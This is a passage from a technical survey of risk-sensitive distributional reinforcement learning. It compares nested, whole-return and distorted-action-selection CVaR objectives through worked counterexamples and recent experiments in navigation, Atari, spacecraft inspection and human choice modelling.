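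In 1975 Porteus proposed keeping the coefficient at k throughout. A single rule for all time steps is then optimal for a nested risk objective, but not for the exponential utility of the discounted return. Thoppe and colleagues prove that, for any policy that uses the same rule at every step, the nested value is never higher than the certainty equivalent of the discounted return. The nested value is therefore a conservative estimate of the certainty equivalent. The policy that maximizes it may not maximize exponential utility, even among policies that use the same rule at every step.

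In one of their examples, the two objectives lead to very different behavior. At each step, a safe action gives a reward of 0 and a risky action gives 1, but the risky action has a 1% chance of leading to a state that gives −10 at every step from then on. With γ = 0.9, always taking the risky action gives the highest mean return. At k = 0.11, an agent with the nested objective never takes the risky action. An agent that maximizes the exponential utility of its discounted return takes the safe action for the first 38 steps and the risky action after that. By then, entering the bad state would reduce its total return, discounted to the start, by less than 2.

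Strong caution is no easier to learn with a fixed coefficient. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the number of samples needed for the nested objective grows as exp(|k|/(1 − γ)), which matches the known lower bound. At γ = 0.9 and k = 1, this factor is again about 22,000.

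## Choosing actions by a distorted expectation

Backward planning is exact for exponential utility, but designers of cautious agents more often want CVaR or another distorted expectation. They usually use distorted action selection, in which the agent learns a return distribution for every action, applies the chosen measure to each distribution, and takes the action with the highest result. Dabney and colleagues gave this method its standard form in 2018 with the implicit quantile network (IQN), which scored highest of the four Atari agents compared earlier.

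### The recipe

QR-DQN's network estimates return quantiles at a fixed set of levels. IQN's network instead takes a quantile level τ as an extra input and estimates that quantile of each action's return, F⁻¹(τ). One set of layers turns the game screen into a list of features, and another turns 64 cosines, from cos(0) to cos(63πτ), into a list of the same length. The network multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and its final layers convert the product into one estimate per action.

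To train the network, the program takes a recorded step in which the agent chose action a in state x, received a reward r and moved to x′. It picks an action a′ for x′ and draws several levels τ and τ′ uniformly between 0 and 1. For each pair of levels, it uses quantile regression to move the estimate at τ toward the target

r + γ × (estimated return at level τ′ for x′ and a′).

To act, IQN goes through four steps:

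1. Draw 32 levels τ uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each τ with β(τ), where β is the distortion written as a map on levels.
3. For each action, average the estimated returns at the new levels.
4. Take the action with the highest average, apart from occasional random moves.

For CVaR at 20%, step 2 multiplies every level by 0.2. In the earlier choice between a sure 50 and a plan that returns 100 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1, about half of the new levels fall below 0.1, where the plan returns −10, and the others give 100. The exact average is 45, so the agent should take the sure 50. But with 32 random levels, the average has a standard deviation of about 10 and exceeds 50 in about 30% of decisions. In an informal check, Dabney and colleagues did not find IQN sensitive to the number of draws. Evenly spaced levels would remove this noise without extra computation.

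### What each distortion does to the tails

Dabney and colleagues list four families of distortion, each with a parameter η. The table shows how much weight an example from each family puts on the worst tenth and the best tenth of returns. Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

| Distortion | Map applied to τ | Weight on worst tenth | Weight on best tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (mean) | τ | 10% | 10% |
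| CVaR at 25% | 0.25τ | 40% | 0% |
| Wang, η = −0.75 | Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) − 0.75) | 30% | 2% |
| Power, η = −2 | 1 − (1 − τ)^(1/3) | 27% | 0.1% |
| Prospect theory, η = 0.71 | τ^η / (τ^η + (1 − τ)^η)^(1/η) | 4.5% | 3% |

CVaR at 25% averages only the worst quarter of outcomes, so an agent using it is indifferent between two actions that differ only in the other three quarters. The Wang distortion, which comes from insurance pricing, gives every outcome some weight. For a normally distributed return, the Wang score with η = −0.75 is the mean minus 0.75 standard deviations. The power distortion with η = −2 gives the mean of the worst of three independent draws, and η = −1 gives the "worse of two draws" measure used earlier. Both distortions are risk-seeking when η is positive.

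The last row comes from prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's account of how people judge gambles. People tend to give extreme outcomes too much weight, and η = 0.71 fits their choices well when the formula is used as a weighting function. The formula then puts 17% of the weight on the worst tenth of outcomes and 21% on the best tenth. But IQN applies the formula to the sampled levels, which gives both tails less weight, so the IQN version does not model human risk attitudes.

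### Are utilities and distortions equivalent?

Utilities and distortions are not equivalent in general, as the earlier example of CVaR and a coin toss showed. But Dabney and colleagues also say that Yaari showed that the two functions are inverses of each other, and this holds for a narrow class of gambles, those that pay a prize h with probability p and otherwise nothing.

Suppose a gamble pays h with probability p and nothing otherwise. An agent with a square-root utility gives it an expected utility of p√h. Squaring this to invert the utility shows that the gamble is worth a sure p²h. An agent that uses the expected value of the worse of two independent draws also values the gamble at p²h, because both draws win with probability p². The two agents therefore agree on such gambles for every prize and every probability.

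The two valuations differ when the losing outcome is no longer zero. After a reward of 100, a coin flip between 0 and 100 makes the total 100 or 200. This total is worth 125 under the distortion and about 145.7 to the square-root agent.

### Two versions of the recipe

The training step above does not specify how the program picks a′, the action at the next state. One option, which we can call distorted targets, is to pick the action with the best distorted score. The learned distributions then describe an agent that will keep choosing cautiously. The other option, which we can call acting-only, is to pick the action with the highest mean and use the distortion only when acting. The distributions then describe a policy that maximizes the mean, which is not the policy the agent follows. Both versions draw τ and τ′ uniformly during training, so readers cannot tell which one a paper used from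 how its training loss samples levels.

A small task shows the difference. An agent that uses CVaR at 50% can stop and take a sure 20, or continue to a state where it chooses between a sure 30 and a coin flip between 0 and 100. In the acting-only version, the agent learns the return from continuing as if it would pick the coin flip, which has the higher mean, 50. That return is 0 or 100, with a CVaR of 0, so the agent stops with 20, even though it would have chosen the sure 30 if it had continued. With distorted targets, the agent correctly predicts that choice, so it continues and gets 30.

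Agents that apply the distortion only when choosing actions are popular because one trained network can be used at every level of caution. Applying the distortion to the training targets normally requires new training for each level, and it still does not generally maximize the CVaR of the whole return.

Papers often fail to distinguish the two versions. Théate and Ernst (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, score actions by a weighted average of the mean and a tail measure such as CVaR. Their algorithm uses this score both for acting and in the target, yet they write that the change has no effect on the learned return distribution. In the task above, the change replaces a coin flip with a sure 30 as the learned return from continuing.

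*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that drawing IQN's levels from the lowest fraction α yields a "CVaR-optimal policy". In its test, one network learns to restock a shop over ten periods with occasional demand spikes, and only the choice of actions then varies, using either all quantiles or the lowest 5%. Over ten training runs, using the lowest 5% improved the CVaR at 5% from −57.5 to −55.3, but it also raised the mean return from 34.9 to 36.4. An accurate mean-maximizing agent would have had a mean of about 40.4, which no cautious rule could have exceeded. The tail gain may therefore come partly from correcting errors in the network.

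### The 2018 Atari experiment

Dabney and colleagues tested distorted targets on six Atari games: Asterix, Assault, Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man, Q*bert and Space Invaders. Two cautious settings scored much higher than ordinary IQN on Asterix and Assault, but the more cautious of them, CVaR at 10%, lost some performance on Q*bert and Space Invaders. A risk-seeking Wang distortion with η = 1.5, which puts 59% of the weight on the best tenth of returns, did significantly worse than ordinary IQN on three games. The prospect-theory version performed almost the same as ordinary IQN.

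These were all average scores, so we cannot tell from them whether the cautious agents had fewer bad games. The improvement also needs explaining, since an agent that maximized its average score could not have a lower average than a cautious one. Dabney and colleagues suggest that caution may act as a rule of thumb for staying alive, which leads to more reward in many games. If so, caution helped the agent learn to pursue the ordinary goal of a high average score.

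They also left open whether the convergence of return distributions could be used to prove convergence for distorted expectations. It can for a fixed policy if the slope of the distortion function is bounded, because the earlier bound on the error in a distorted expectation then applies. This argument is not enough for control, because each update can also change the policy whose returns the agent is estimating.

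### Continuous actions

IQN scores every available action, which is impossible when an action is a continuous quantity such as the force on a robot's joint. *DSAC* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead uses two networks. A critic learns the quantiles of the return, and an actor learns to output actions that the critic scores highly. The actor chooses partly at random and receives a bonus for doing so, to encourage exploration. In the cautious version, the critic separates the return from rewards from the return from this bonus, and the risk measure applies only to the rewards. Because the critic evaluates the actor's own policy, *DSAC* is the continuous counterpart of distorted targets.

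Ma and colleagues prove that the return distributions converge to a single limit when the actor maximizes the mean plus the bonus. A partly random policy changes gradually as the estimates change, which avoids the sudden switches between nearly equal actions described earlier. Ma and colleagues do not prove convergence for the cautious version.

The experiments tested caution in two simulated navigation tasks. A point, or a four-legged robot called Ant, has to reach a goal near a danger zone where it may incur a large penalty, most often near the center. The table shows results averaged over five training runs. The semideviation objective is the mean minus the root-mean-square shortfall below the mean.

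| Training objective | Point: mean | Point: CVaR at 10% | Ant: mean | Ant: CVaR at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −7.20 | −13.6 | −442 | −813 |
| CVaR at 25% | −7.13 | −11.0 | −427 | −776 |
| CVaR at 10% | −7.35 | −10.8 | −920 | −1,623 |
| Cautious Wang | −7.12 | −11.3 | −384 | −651 |
| Semideviation | −7.20 | −11.0 | −397 | −718 |

In the simple task, the agent trained for CVaR at 10% had the best CVaR at 10%, as intended, and its mean was only slightly lower. With Ant, the same objective produced by far the worst CVaR at 10%, and the robot failed to learn the task in the time available. Ma and colleagues attribute this to poor exploration, because the objective puts too little weight on good outcomes. The Wang distortion gives those outcomes some weight, and it did best on every measure.

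In Ant, three of the four cautious agents had a higher mean than the agent trained to maximize the mean, so some of their advantage came from better learning, as it did in Atari and the shop.

Ma and colleagues define distortions as weighting functions, whereas Dabney and colleagues define them as maps on quantile levels. This reverses the sign of the Wang parameter, so a value of +0.75 makes DSAC cautious but IQN risk-seeking.

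### Adjustable caution

A robot may need to be more cautious in a crowd than in an empty corridor. *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (Choi, Dance and colleagues, 2021) extended an earlier version of DSAC by giving the risk level to both the actor and the critic as an input. The program draws a new level for each training episode, so the networks learn a range of policies and their return distributions. The user can then change the level without retraining, and the distributions still describe the policy the robot is following.

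Choi and colleagues trained a wheeled robot in simulation and tested it for 500 episodes in 50 new environments. The table shows results with sparse sensors, which measured the distance to obstacles only every 20 degrees. SAC is an ordinary actor-critic agent that maximizes the mean.

| Agent | Collisions per episode | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 1.62 | 492 |
| SAC variant with double collision penalty | 0.81 | 506 |
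| Risk-conditioned, CVaR at 100% (the mean) | 0.55 | 505 |
| Risk-conditioned, CVaR at 50% | 0.29 | 512 |
| Risk-conditioned, CVaR at 25% | 0.19 | 488 |

Lowering the CVaR level steadily reduced collisions with little loss of reward, but most of the improvement over SAC was already present at CVaR 100%, where the agent is risk-neutral. When the robot's sensors were limited to a narrow forward view, the reward fell from 459 at CVaR 100% to 404 at 25%, so the reward lost to caution depended on the robot's field of view.

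Choi and colleagues also ran the agents on a real robot along a 54-meter office course, once in each direction. SAC collided five times in total, and no risk-conditioned agent collided more than once. Two runs per agent are too few to compare risk levels.

### Recent applications

Applying CVaR when choosing actions, but not during training, worked badly in a simulated navigation test. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, simulated a boat that had to avoid obstacles in currents it could not observe. Their baseline was an IQN agent trained to maximize mean return. In the hardest setting, with ten obstacles and eight vortices, it reached the goal in 73.3% of trials when it acted on the mean, 67.3% at CVaR 75%, 43.3% at CVaR 50% and 17.3% at CVaR 25%. In the easiest setting, its successful trips took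 an average of 83 seconds at CVaR 25% and 35 seconds when it acted on the mean.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to CVaR, which discards most of the return distribution. The mismatch between the trained and executed policies may also contribute, since every prediction assumes that the boat will go back to maximizing the mean return after one step. The predictions for Choi and colleagues' robot accounted for its cautious policy, and it did not fail in this way at CVaR 25%, though its task was different.

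During training, the paper's new method gives the quantiles random weights, both for acting and for choosing the action in the target. The weights gradually become uniform, so the network ends up learning about a policy that maximizes the mean. The trained agent scores each action by its average return under the worst weights within a small Kullback–Leibler divergence of uniform. This raised the success rate in the hardest setting to 86.7%, from 82.7% when the same network acted on the mean.

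The caution is very mild. For a normally distributed return, the chosen distance lowers the score by 0.1 standard deviations, whereas CVaR at 25% lowers it by 1.27. Choosing actions by CVaR at 25% with the same boat network succeeded in only 8.7% of trials in the hardest setting. In a second task, with an indoor drone, the distance was 50 times smaller, and the success rate was 84.3%, compared with 84.0% when choosing actions by the mean. The results are therefore stronger evidence for the new training method than for caution.

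Spacecraft inspection gave better results for caution. Abdin (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, trained QR-DQN to choose which pieces of orbital debris a craft should visit in 25 days. Some inspections are risky: they earn a bonus of 2.5 if they succeed, but have a 15% chance of failing and losing 8. The agent scores each action by the mean return minus λ times the variance, both when acting and in the target. Abdin evaluated it on 4,000 simulated missions:

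| λ | Mean return | Variance | Chance of a negative return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.96 | 42.3 | 12.9% |
| 0.1 | 7.84 | 28.7 | 10.0% |
| 0.3 | 6.66 | 20.2 | 7.5% |

With only five targets, Abdin could list every possible visiting order and calculate the highest mean achievable at each variance. The learned policies reached 94% to 96% of that maximum.

This task is unusually favorable to the recipe. The visiting order determines which states the craft passes through, and the inspections succeed or fail independently, so their variances and scores add up. The mean minus a multiple of the variance usually violates the independence property, but choosing greedily is safe here because no random transition mixes different states within one mission. A task in which failures changed the later options would be a harder test.

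The recipe is also simpler when there are no later decisions to predict, because its two versions coincide. *Risk-Aware Generative Inpainting for Optimized Design Editing of EV Battery Cooling Channels* (Jeong, Lee and Kang, 2026) uses an IQN-style network to choose where a generative model should redraw part of a cooling channel. The same edit can turn out differently each time, so the network learns a distribution of improvements for each location, directly from eight recorded outcomes. The user ranks the locations by the worst quarter, the best quarter or nearly all of that distribution. Jeong and colleagues found that training the same network by reinforcement learning made its probabilities less accurate. Even the directly trained network failed a standard calibration test, although its rankings beat random editing in most configurations.

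### Seeking risk on purpose

A risk-seeking distortion makes sense when failures do little harm and only the best result counts. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) describes AlphaTensor, an agent that looked for ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications of individual numbers. It played a single-player game in which every move adds one multiplication and loses one point. A network predicted the distribution of the remaining return, and the agent favored moves for which that distribution had a good upper tail.

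Because the agent can play many times and keep the best game, a move that leads to 47 or 60 multiplications with equal chance is more useful than one that always leads to 49, even though the first move has a worse mean. The expected best result of n independent games equals the distorted expectation of a whole game's return under the risk-seeking power distortion with η = n − 1. AlphaTensor found a method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices that uses 47 multiplications in arithmetic modulo 2, two fewer than the previous record, set in 1969. Later work has improved on its matrix-multiplication results.

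## What distorted action selection optimizes and what it misses

In a task with a fixed number of steps, distorted action selection finds a policy in which each decision is the agent's best response to the decisions it will make later. As earlier examples showed, picking the action with the best CVaR in every state does not generally give the best CVaR for the whole task. It also does not generally optimize a nested risk objective, which applies the risk measure again at every step.

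### Two possible objectives

The whole-return objective applies the risk measure once, at the start, to the full return G. With CVaR at level α, the best policy maximizes CVaR_α(G), and its actions may depend on history.

The nested risk objective works one step at a time. Write D(x, a) for the best nested value after taking action a in state x. Then

D(x, a) = CVaR_α[R + γ max over a′ of D(X′, a′)].

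For each possible next state, the agent takes the best value available there and treats it as certain. It adds the immediate reward and computes the CVaR over the possible outcomes of this one step. Ruszczyński's *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* (2009) derived equations of this kind for tasks with a fixed number of steps and for discounted tasks that never end.

The nested equation is as easy to solve as the ordinary Bellman equation. If every outcome changes by at most some amount, the CVaR changes by at most that amount. Each update therefore multiplies the largest error by at most γ, as in the ordinary case, and the estimates converge. Taking the action with the highest D in each state is then optimal for this objective.

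Nested risk measures keep preferences consistent over time, and Ruszczyński and Çavuş show in *Risk-Averse Optimal Paths* that the nesting follows from this consistency. If preferences are consistent, the agent can replace everything after a given step with a single amount that it values equally, without changing the value of the whole plan. Repeating this replacement from the last step back to the first produces a series of risk measures, each nested inside the one for the step before it.

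Distorted action selection, in the version that also applies the distortion to its training targets, solves a different equation:

Z(x, a) =ᴰ R + γZ(X′, A′), where A′ is the action with the highest CVaR_α[Z(X′, a′)].

Here the agent passes a whole distribution back from each state and uses CVaR only to choose between distributions. With the mean, or with exponential utility without discounting, both equations give the policy that is best for the whole return. With CVaR, the two equations can give different policies, and both can differ from the one that is best for the whole return.

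### Lim and Malik's counterexamples

Lim and Malik proved in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (2022) that distorted action selection does not generally reach the optimum of either objective. Their proof uses small tasks without discounting. In the versions below, the agent uses CVaR at 40%.

In one task, the agent can take a certain return of 0.01 or toss a fair coin. Heads gives a return of 1. After tails it has to toss again, and the return is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Tossing therefore returns 0 with probability 0.25 and 1 otherwise, so its CVaR at level 0.4 is (0.25 × 0 + 0.15 × 1) / 0.4 = 0.375. Distorted action selection computes this distribution correctly and chooses the toss.

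The sure 0.01 is optimal under the nested objective. If the first toss lands tails, the worst 40% of outcomes of the second toss are all zeros, so the value after tails is 0. At the start, the value after the first toss is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the worst 40% is again 0. Distorted action selection therefore does not choose the nested optimum, although its choice in this task is best for the whole return.

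In another task, the agent makes its choice after a coin toss. Heads gives a return of 1. After tails, the agent chooses between a sure 0.01 and a second toss for 0 or 1. At that point the second toss has a CVaR of 0, so distorted action selection takes the 0.01. The whole return is then 0.01 or 1 with equal probability, and its CVaR is 0.01. Choosing the second toss would raise that CVaR to 0.375. The agent doesn't need memory to achieve this, because a Markov policy can always choose the second toss.

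In this second task the nested objective also favors the 0.01, so each of these tasks rules out only one objective. We can combine them, with slightly different payments, into a single task where distorted action selection misses both. The agent starts by choosing one of three options:

- Safe: a sure 0.02.
- Two coins: a return of 0 if both land tails, and 1 otherwise.
- Coin, then choice: 2 for heads. After tails, a choice between a sure 0.01 and a coin toss for 0 or 2.

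| First action | Score under distorted action selection | Nested value | Best CVaR of the whole return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.02 | **0.02** | 0.02 |
| Two coins | **0.375** | 0 | 0.375 |
| Coin, then choice | 0.01 | 0.01 | **0.75** |

Distorted action selection chooses the two coins, but the safe option is best under the nested objective, and the coin followed by a choice is best under the whole-return objective.

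Such losses can occur in ordinary tasks. In a simulation by Lim and Malik, the agent passes through three successive states, with γ = 0.9. In each state it chooses between two normally distributed rewards, a risky one with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 and a safer one with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4. For a single reward, the CVaR at 70% is 0.50 for the risky choice and 0.60 for the safe one. Over three independent rewards, good and bad luck partly cancel, which favors the risky choice. Always choosing it gives a CVaR of 1.93, while always choosing the safe one gives 1.86.

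Distorted action selection plays safe in all three states. In the last state it considers only one reward, so it ignores the cancellation. In the earlier states, it assumes that it will play safe later, which leaves less risk to cancel. At CVaR levels between about 65% and 81%, the agent plays safe in the last state even though always taking the risk would be better. (Lim and Malik put the limits at about 62% and 83%, from simulated returns.)

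### How nested caution compounds

*Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a much larger loss. The agent chooses twice between a sure −5 and a gamble that yields 100 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1, and the objective is CVaR at 10%.

At the second choice, the −10 outcome makes up exactly the worst tenth of the gamble, so the agent prefers the sure −5. At the first choice, it expects to lose 5 later, so gambling now would give a total of 95 or −15, with a CVaR of −15, while the sure option would give −10. The agent therefore takes −5 twice and ends with −10.

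If it gambled twice, the total would be 200 with probability 0.81, 90 with probability 0.18 and −20 with probability 0.01. The worst tenth consists of the 1% chance of −20 and another 9% from the outcomes of 90, so the CVaR is

(0.01 × (−20) + 0.09 × 90) / 0.1 = 79.

The paper's first version gives 7.9 because it omits the division by 0.1. No policy can do better than 79, even one with memory.

In this example the update settles on the wrong policy after two rounds, although Zhou and colleagues describe it as failing to converge. A Markov policy that always gambles is optimal here, so the agent does not have to take its past rewards into account. Zhou and colleagues conclude that it does, which is true of many other tasks. The agent goes wrong because it applies the same 10% level to the second gamble alone as to the two together.

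Here the nested objective leads to the same choices as distorted action selection. The later return is a sure −5, so passing back its distribution is equivalent to passing back a single number.

The nested objective also shows how caution compounds. It values each gamble at −10, its worst outcome, and adds these values up. For two gambles the total is −20, which happens only 1% of the time, although the agent's stated concern is the worst 10%. The gap grows with the number of choices:

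| Number of choices | Always taking −5 | Always gambling: CVaR at 10% | Always gambling: nested value | Chance of a return that low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | −10 | −10 | 10% |
| 2 | −10 | 79 | −20 | 1% |
| 10 | −50 | 687 | −100 | 1 in 10 billion |

With ten choices, an agent accepts a guaranteed loss of 50 under both distorted action selection and the nested objective. In general, applying CVaR at level α over n steps can restrict the evaluation to a fraction αⁿ of all runs.

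The nested objective can also be less cautious than the whole-return objective. Suppose an agent gets 1 if it succeeds twice in a row, with a 70% chance each time, and otherwise gets 0. It gets 1 in 49% of runs, so the CVaR of its whole return at 50% is 0. After a first success, the worst half of outcomes contains 30 percentage points of failure and 20 of success, which gives a nested value of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. At the start, the worst half contains 30 points of 0 and 20 points of 0.4, which gives a nested value of 0.16. An agent maximizing the nested objective would therefore choose this gamble over a sure 0.01, while an agent maximizing the whole-return objective would take the sure 0.01. Lim and Malik use an example of this form to show that the nested value can be too optimistic.

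A nested value of 0.16 is hard to interpret because it is not the average return over any particular fraction of runs. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Beyond CVaR*, regard this as a practical limit on nested objectives. By contrast, one can check a claim about the CVaR of the whole return by running the policy many times and averaging the worst returns.

### An equilibrium among successive selves

The most favorable reading of distorted action selection comes from game theory. *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems* treats the agent at each time step as a separate player, who controls one decision and judges the future by its own preferences. Let Q_t(x, u) be the score that the player at time t gives to action u in state x, if all later players follow the policy π. The policy is a subgame perfect equilibrium if

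Q_t(x, π_t(x)) ≥ Q_t(x, u) for every time t, state x and action u.

In other words, no player can improve its own score by changing its decision while the later players keep theirs.

This is the plan of the sophisticated agent described earlier. The backward procedure finds this plan in a task with a fixed number of steps. Distorted action selection also finds it if it uses exact return distributions and distorted targets.

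In their paper, Lesmana and Pun distinguish this equilibrium policy from the precommitted policy described earlier and from the dynamically optimal policy. An agent following the dynamically optimal policy makes a new best plan at every step and carries out only the plan's first action. Unlike the equilibrium agent, it does not account for its later changes of plan.

We can compare the three by extending the earlier example with CVaR at 50%. Half the time the agent receives 1,000, and otherwise it chooses between a sure 10 and a coin flip between 0 and 100. Now suppose that, before any of this happens, the agent can replace the later choice with a sure 15.

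| Policy | At the start | At the later choice | CVaR at 50% of the whole return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precommitted | Keeps the choice | Flips the coin | 50 |
| Equilibrium | Exchanges it for 15 | No choice left | 15 |
| Dynamically optimal | Keeps the choice | Takes the sure 10 | 10 |

The dynamically optimal agent keeps the choice because it plans to flip the coin, but then takes the 10. It ends up with 10 or 1,000, whereas the exchange would have given it 15 or 1,000 with the same probabilities. Anyone who prefers more to less would reject its behavior, whatever their attitude to risk. *Quantile Reinforcement Learning* (2016) warns that replanning at every step can produce such dominated results when preferences are inconsistent.

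The equilibrium agent avoids this loss because it predicts its own behavior correctly. This matters if nobody can bind the agent to its original plan, for example because another program will control the later steps. The agent then cannot get 50, and 15 is the best it can get from the start. But a designer who controls the whole policy has no reason to accept 15 when 50 is available.

In the 2025 talk *What Distributional Reinforcement Learning is Learning?*, Pun applies the equilibrium reading to distributional agents that learn quantiles and choose actions by a measure from prospect theory. Pun characterizes their behavior as an approximate equilibrium and examines when an equilibrium may be more desirable than a precommitted plan.

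The equilibrium reading has limits. Ordinary reinforcement learning can improve a policy in rounds because a continuation that is better at every later state cannot make the earlier states worse. Sobel showed in 1982 that this can fail for objectives that involve variance, as Lesmana and Pun note. It also fails for CVaR in the table's example, where changing the later choice from the coin flip to the sure 10 raises the score at that state from 0 to 10 but lowers the score at the start from 50 to 10.

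Lesmana and Pun therefore change what counts as an improvement. Their algorithm works backward from the last decision and evaluates each player's choice by what the later players will now do. In a task without a last step, the algorithm has no obvious place to start. The estimates may also keep changing in such a task, as they can even when the agent maximizes its mean return.

The reading also fits expected utility less naturally, because we would have to assume that each later player has forgotten what the agent already earned. It is simpler to say that the agent lacks information it needs.

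### Applying the distortion only when acting

The equilibrium interpretation does not apply when the distortion is used only to select actions. In that case, the learned distributions describe a policy that maximizes the mean, so each action is a best response to later decisions that the agent will not make.

In the task with the exchange, this agent's estimates assume that it will flip the coin at the later choice, because the flip has a higher mean (50) than the sure 10. At the start, it therefore estimates a CVaR of 50 for keeping the choice and rejects the 15. When it reaches the choice, it applies CVaR to the two actions and takes the 10, which gives it the worst result in the table even though it uses the same method throughout.

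In an earlier example, an acting-only agent made the opposite mistake and stopped too soon because it expected to act recklessly later. The error can therefore make the agent take too much risk or too little. Lowering α does not reliably correct the error, because the predictions are still based on risk-neutral later choices.

The agent also mispredicts its own returns. Its learned distribution at the start has a CVaR of 50, but its actual return has a CVaR of 10. Prasad (2026) observes in *Auditing the Risk Claims of Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that people increasingly take such distributions at face value, including for safety monitoring. A monitor that relied on this agent's predictions would overstate the agent's worst-case performance, even if the network had learned the mean-maximizing policy's returns perfectly. The remedy is to evaluate the policy the agent actually follows,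 by learning its return distribution separately or running it many times from the start.

### Comparison with human choices

Psychologists have modeled human planning with the same three uses of CVaR. Gagne and Dayan's *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) compares fixed CVaR, which applies the same level to the return from each state, with precommitted and nested CVaR. Fixed CVaR corresponds to distorted action selection. In one of the paper's decision trees, however, the fixed agent makes a plan and then abandons it, like the dynamically optimal agent above and unlike an equilibrium agent, which would have foreseen the change.

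They fitted fixed CVaR to the choices of 792 people in the two-step task, a standard experiment in which a person's first choice affects, partly by chance, which second choice they face. They found considerable risk aversion. Their companion paper, *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021), explains that researchers who leave risk out of their analysis can mistake this aversion for a habit of repeating earlier choices or for slow learning. For example, someone who keeps choosing a familiar option may be avoiding a bad outcome.

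These results support including risk in models of human choice but do not show that people use fixed CVaR. According to the companion paper, the two-step task was not designed to measure risk preferences or to distinguish the three forms of CVaR.

They can differ in a task with more steps. Sui, Dayan and Lloyd (2024) apply precommitted and nested CVaR to a balloon task, in which each pump earns more money but may burst the balloon and lose everything. Suppose each pump adds 1 and has a 10% chance of bursting the balloon, and a person uses CVaR at 50%. A plan to stop after three pumps succeeds with probability 0.729, so its CVaR is 0.229 × 3 / 0.5 = 1.37. The CVaR is 1.25 for four pumps and 1.24 for two, so the precommitted plan is to stop after three.

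After three successful pumps, the risk of those pumps has passed. A fourth would bring the total to 4 with probability 0.9, for a CVaR of 0.4 × 4 / 0.5 = 3.2, which is better than stopping with 3. A fifth would have a CVaR of exactly 4, no better than stopping with 4. A person who recalculates CVaR at each step, or uses nested CVaR, therefore stops after four pumps.

Here the precommitted plan is the most cautious, whereas in the gambling example it was the boldest. An experimenter could detect inconsistency by asking people at the start how many times they intend to pump the balloon, then letting them decide one pump at a time. A dynamically optimal person would say three and a person with nested preferences would say four, but both would pump four times, so the number of pumps alone would not distinguish them.

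### A heuristic or an aid to exploration?

Distorted action selection may produce useful cautious behavior even if it does not optimize the stated objective. It requires little computation and no memory of past rewards, and in several of the experiments described earlier it reduced collisions or improved the worst outcomes. These are reasonable grounds for using it if designers treat the CVaR level as a setting to adjust and measure the risk of the whole return separately.

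In the gambling example, such an adjustment raises the CVaR at 10% from −10 to 79, the best possible. If the agent chooses actions by CVaR at 11% instead of 10%, a single gamble scores (0.1 × (−10) + 0.01 × 100) / 0.11 = 0, which is better than −5, so the agent gambles twice. A designer who tried several levels and ran each resulting policy from the start would find this easily, but would miss it by assuming that the 10% level must be right for an objective of CVaR at 10%.

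Tuning the risk level does not always work, because a single level applies the same caution everywhere, while the best policy may need more caution on some paths than on others. When the right choice in a state depends on past rewards, a Markov rule cannot reproduce it at any level. The best tuned level is still a useful baseline, since a more complicated method should at least outperform it.

Evidence from Atari games is mixed. Dabney and colleagues found that cautious settings greatly raised the average score on Asterix. Lim and Malik tested the same game with CVaR at 25%, training each agent three times for 30 million steps and playing 100 games per run. They measured the discounted return from the start of the game. Distorted action selection produced less spread-out returns than a risk-neutral agent, but it had a lower mean and a worse CVaR at 25%, which it was meant to improve.

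The two experiments measured different things, and longer training might have changed Lim and Malik's results. But a narrower spread of returns does not make an agent safer if the whole distribution has shifted toward lower returns. Moghimi and Ku report that applying a fixed risk measure at each step often makes agents overly conservative, which fits both this result and the gambling example.

Distortions are easier to defend when used for exploration. If an agent uses a risk-seeking distortion only to choose what to try during training, and learns a mean-maximizing policy from the results, the distortion does not have to match any objective for the whole return. Lim and Malik cite work by Mavrin and colleagues that uses return distributions in this general way to improve exploration.

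The main difficulty is that return distributions describe randomness in outcomes, not what the agent has yet to learn. A risk-seeking agent that knows a lottery's exact odds would keep buying tickets because their returns have a long upper tail, and it would learn nothing new. To explore efficiently, the agent has to reduce the distortion over time or estimate its uncertainty separately.

An agent that avoids actions with a bad estimated lower tail during training may never collect the data that would show the tail to be better than it seemed. Keramati and colleagues proposed making such an agent optimistic about actions it has rarely tried, which lets it be cautious about known risks without avoiding everything unfamiliar. Lim and Malik suggest that this could also help their own method.

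### Recent papers that blur the objectives

Although Lim and Malik published their counterexamples in 2022, some papers still treat the different objectives as the same. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* calls the result of acting-only selection optimal for CVaR. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) is a more technical example. Inverse reinforcement learning uses an expert's behavior to infer what rewards the expert is pursuing, and Wu and colleagues extend it to random rewards and cautious experts.

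They state their policy objective as a distorted expectation of the whole return, plus a bonus for choosing actions partly at random. Their practical algorithm updates the policy separately in each state, giving more probability to actions whose own return distributions score well, which is distorted action selection with some randomness. Their convergence analysis uses a third formulation, a nested Bellman operator, and they call the resulting policy optimal for the risk measure.

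These formulations agree for the mean but can lead to different policies for CVaR at 5%, which the main experiments use. The convergence theorem therefore does not show that the algorithm maximizes the objective stated at the start.

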